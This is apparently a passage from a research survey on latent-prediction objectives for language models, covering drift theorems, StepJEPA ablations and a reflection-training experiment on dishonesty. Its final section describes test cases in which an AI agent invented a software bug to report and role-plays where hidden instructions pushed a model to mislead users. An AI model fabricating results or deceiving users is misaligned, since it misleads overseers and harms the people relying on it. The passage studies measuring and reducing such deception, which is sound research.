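Some latent objectives for large models are designed to avoid averaging. CoCoMix assigns probabilities to dictionary entries, so it can split probability between "positive" and "negative" as a token predictor does. NextLat's small network receives the real next token before it predicts the next hidden state, which removes most of the uncertainty. Dinh and Vo's results therefore count much less against these two than against latent objectives that do average.

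### What a low latent loss guarantees

*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* compares three kinds of error: the ordinary token loss, the error in predicting the next hidden state from the real current one, and the error after several steps in which each prediction becomes the next input. Its theorems show that a low value for one of these may give no information about the others.

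If a model has the same hidden state for every text, it can predict the next state perfectly, so the latent loss is zero over any number of steps. But the model can then predict tokens only by guessing from how common each one is. A modest drop in latent loss need not mean progress either. Halving every hidden state and doubling the output matrix divides the squared latent error by four but leaves all token probabilities unchanged.

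A model that predicts tokens perfectly can also accumulate errors when it runs on its own predicted states. Suppose one part of the hidden state holds everything needed to predict the next token, and another part holds a number that changes randomly at each step and that the output matrix ignores. If each change adds an average squared error of 1, the predicted state has an average squared error of 8 after eight steps. This error doesn't affect the token predictions, so the token loss doesn't measure it.

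Errors grow more slowly if the state gradually forgets its past. Take a state that consists of a single number and follows

$$z_{t+1} = 0.9\,z_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The best prediction is $0.9\,z_t$, and its average squared error is 1. When this prediction becomes the next input, the old error shrinks by a factor of 0.9, so its square shrinks to 0.81, and new noise adds another 1. The total after two steps is 1.81. After eight, it is

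$$1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots + 0.81^7 = \frac{1-0.81^8}{1-0.81} \approx 4.29 .$$

The predictor's error reaches 5.08 after sixteen steps and never exceeds 5.26. Even the best possible predictor falls behind here, because the noise stands for new information that a model receives at every step when it reads real text but not when it runs on its own states.

The paper applies this result to continuous thoughts, but it applies only loosely. Coconut feeds its hidden states back in as inputs during training and scores the text that follows, so there are no correct hidden states for its thoughts to drift from. The result is more relevant to methods that learn to predict the hidden states of real text and then have to continue without that text.

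### Predicting one reasoning step at a time

Elshabrawy, Utiyama and Aji (2026), in *StepJEPA*, try to deal with collapse and drift together. Their target is a whole reasoning step instead of a token's hidden state. A single transformer does the following during training:

1. It reads each written step, such as "4 × 20 = 80", and compresses it into two or three vectors.
2. From the problem and the vectors so far, it predicts the vectors for the next step. The latent loss is the squared error of this prediction.
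3. It learns to turn both the real and the predicted vectors back into the text of the step, which anchors them to tokens.
4. SIGReg keeps the vectors for different steps spread out.
5. It also practises continuing from its own predictions, so that it learns to tolerate some drift.

After training, the model needs only the problem. It predicts one step after another in vectors, decides when to stop and writes the answer. To isolate the effect of the latent loss, the researchers removed it and kept the rest of the system the same:

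| Task | Parameters | With latent loss | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProntoQA), no pretraining | 19 million | 99.3% | 50.8% |
| Arithmetic, as long as in training | 124 million | 89.6% | 73.8% |
| Arithmetic, 8 operations (trained on 3 to 6) | 124 million | 60.2% | 27.0% |
| Mazes, 16 to 20 cells (trained on 4 to 12) | 164 million | 74.2% | 0.0% |
| Logic puzzles (ProsQA) | 124 million | 94.4% | 95.0% |
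| Deduction, 9 to 10 steps | 124 million | 47.2% | 64.0% |

This is some of the best evidence so far that a latent target can itself improve a model, because the extra layers and positions are the same in both columns. The model also depends on its predicted steps, since shuffling or zeroing them reduced accuracy to chance or close to zero. By contrast, Coconut and CODI could solve logic puzzles without their continuous thoughts. In the last row, the model without the latent loss probably used a shortcut in the prompt, because it often answered correctly even with shuffled steps.

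Some of the gaps may be less reliable than they look. Most of the arithmetic results come from a single training run. On ProntoQA, accuracy stayed at chance until about the 28th of 40 passes through the data and then rose suddenly, so the version without the latent loss might have caught up with more training. The 47.2% on long deductions suggests that drift also remains a problem.

Elshabrawy and colleagues acknowledge that squared error can still average together several valid next steps, and word problems often allow more than one. On grade-school maths, their model scored 45.0%, slightly above the 43.1% for written steps, but PCCoT, a method with a fixed number of continuous thoughts, scored 48.6%. The largest gains came on artificial tasks, where the next step is usually clear.

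StepJEPA also gives less support to the original argument than its results might suggest. Tack and colleagues reason from concepts that ordinary training has already produced, whereas StepJEPA learns its targets from written solutions that are already divided into steps, and on ProntoQA it started from random weights. It could work just as well even if interpretability researchers had found no concepts in language models. Most text isn't divided into such steps, so the method is not yet an alternative to next-token prediction for pretraining.

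### Changing hidden states through text

Researchers can also change hidden states deliberately without using them as training targets. Anthropic's researchers tried this in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens. They argued that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it thinks in that situation, even when nobody asks it to comment. They call the method counterfactual reflection training.

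The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten thousand tasks and interrupted each one partway through with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" A copy of the same model wrote a reply of two to four paragraphs using twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained Haiku to give the same reply without them. The loss covered only the words of the reply, so the training never rewarded a better action in the task itself.

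They tested the model without ever asking it to reflect. In 27 transcripts, an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one to report. The model had to summarise the agent's progress, and another model scored the summary from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real. In 100 role-plays, hidden instructions told the model to mislead the user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to earn a larger fee. The lens showed words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more often after training, before the model had written anything. To find out whether these representations caused the improvement, the researchers deleted the lens vectors for such words in both versions of the model:

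| Average dishonesty score | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Invented bugs, vectors deleted | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Role-plays | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Role-plays, vectors deleted | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the invented bugs, deleting the vectors removed nearly all of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. The role-play result is less convincing. Deleting the vectors also made the original model more deceptive, so part of the rise in deception from 0.05 to 0.23 is unrelated to the training. With the vectors deleted from both models, the trained model was still better by 0.25 points, compared with 0.33 before, so most of its improvement must depend on something other than those vectors.

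This experiment supports the sceptic's view that the token loss can be enough, but only if the training text is carefully chosen. Small models that learned abstract variables also needed more varied data rather than a new objective. Because the experiment used the original Haiku as its baseline, it does not show that the reflection question is essential. Training on the same replies presented as ordinary documents might have had a similar effect.

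The method also requires someone to put the desired thought into words, which is easy for honesty but would be harder for the character counts that Claude uses to break lines. Researchers could not find these counts with the Jacobian lens until they asked for them.
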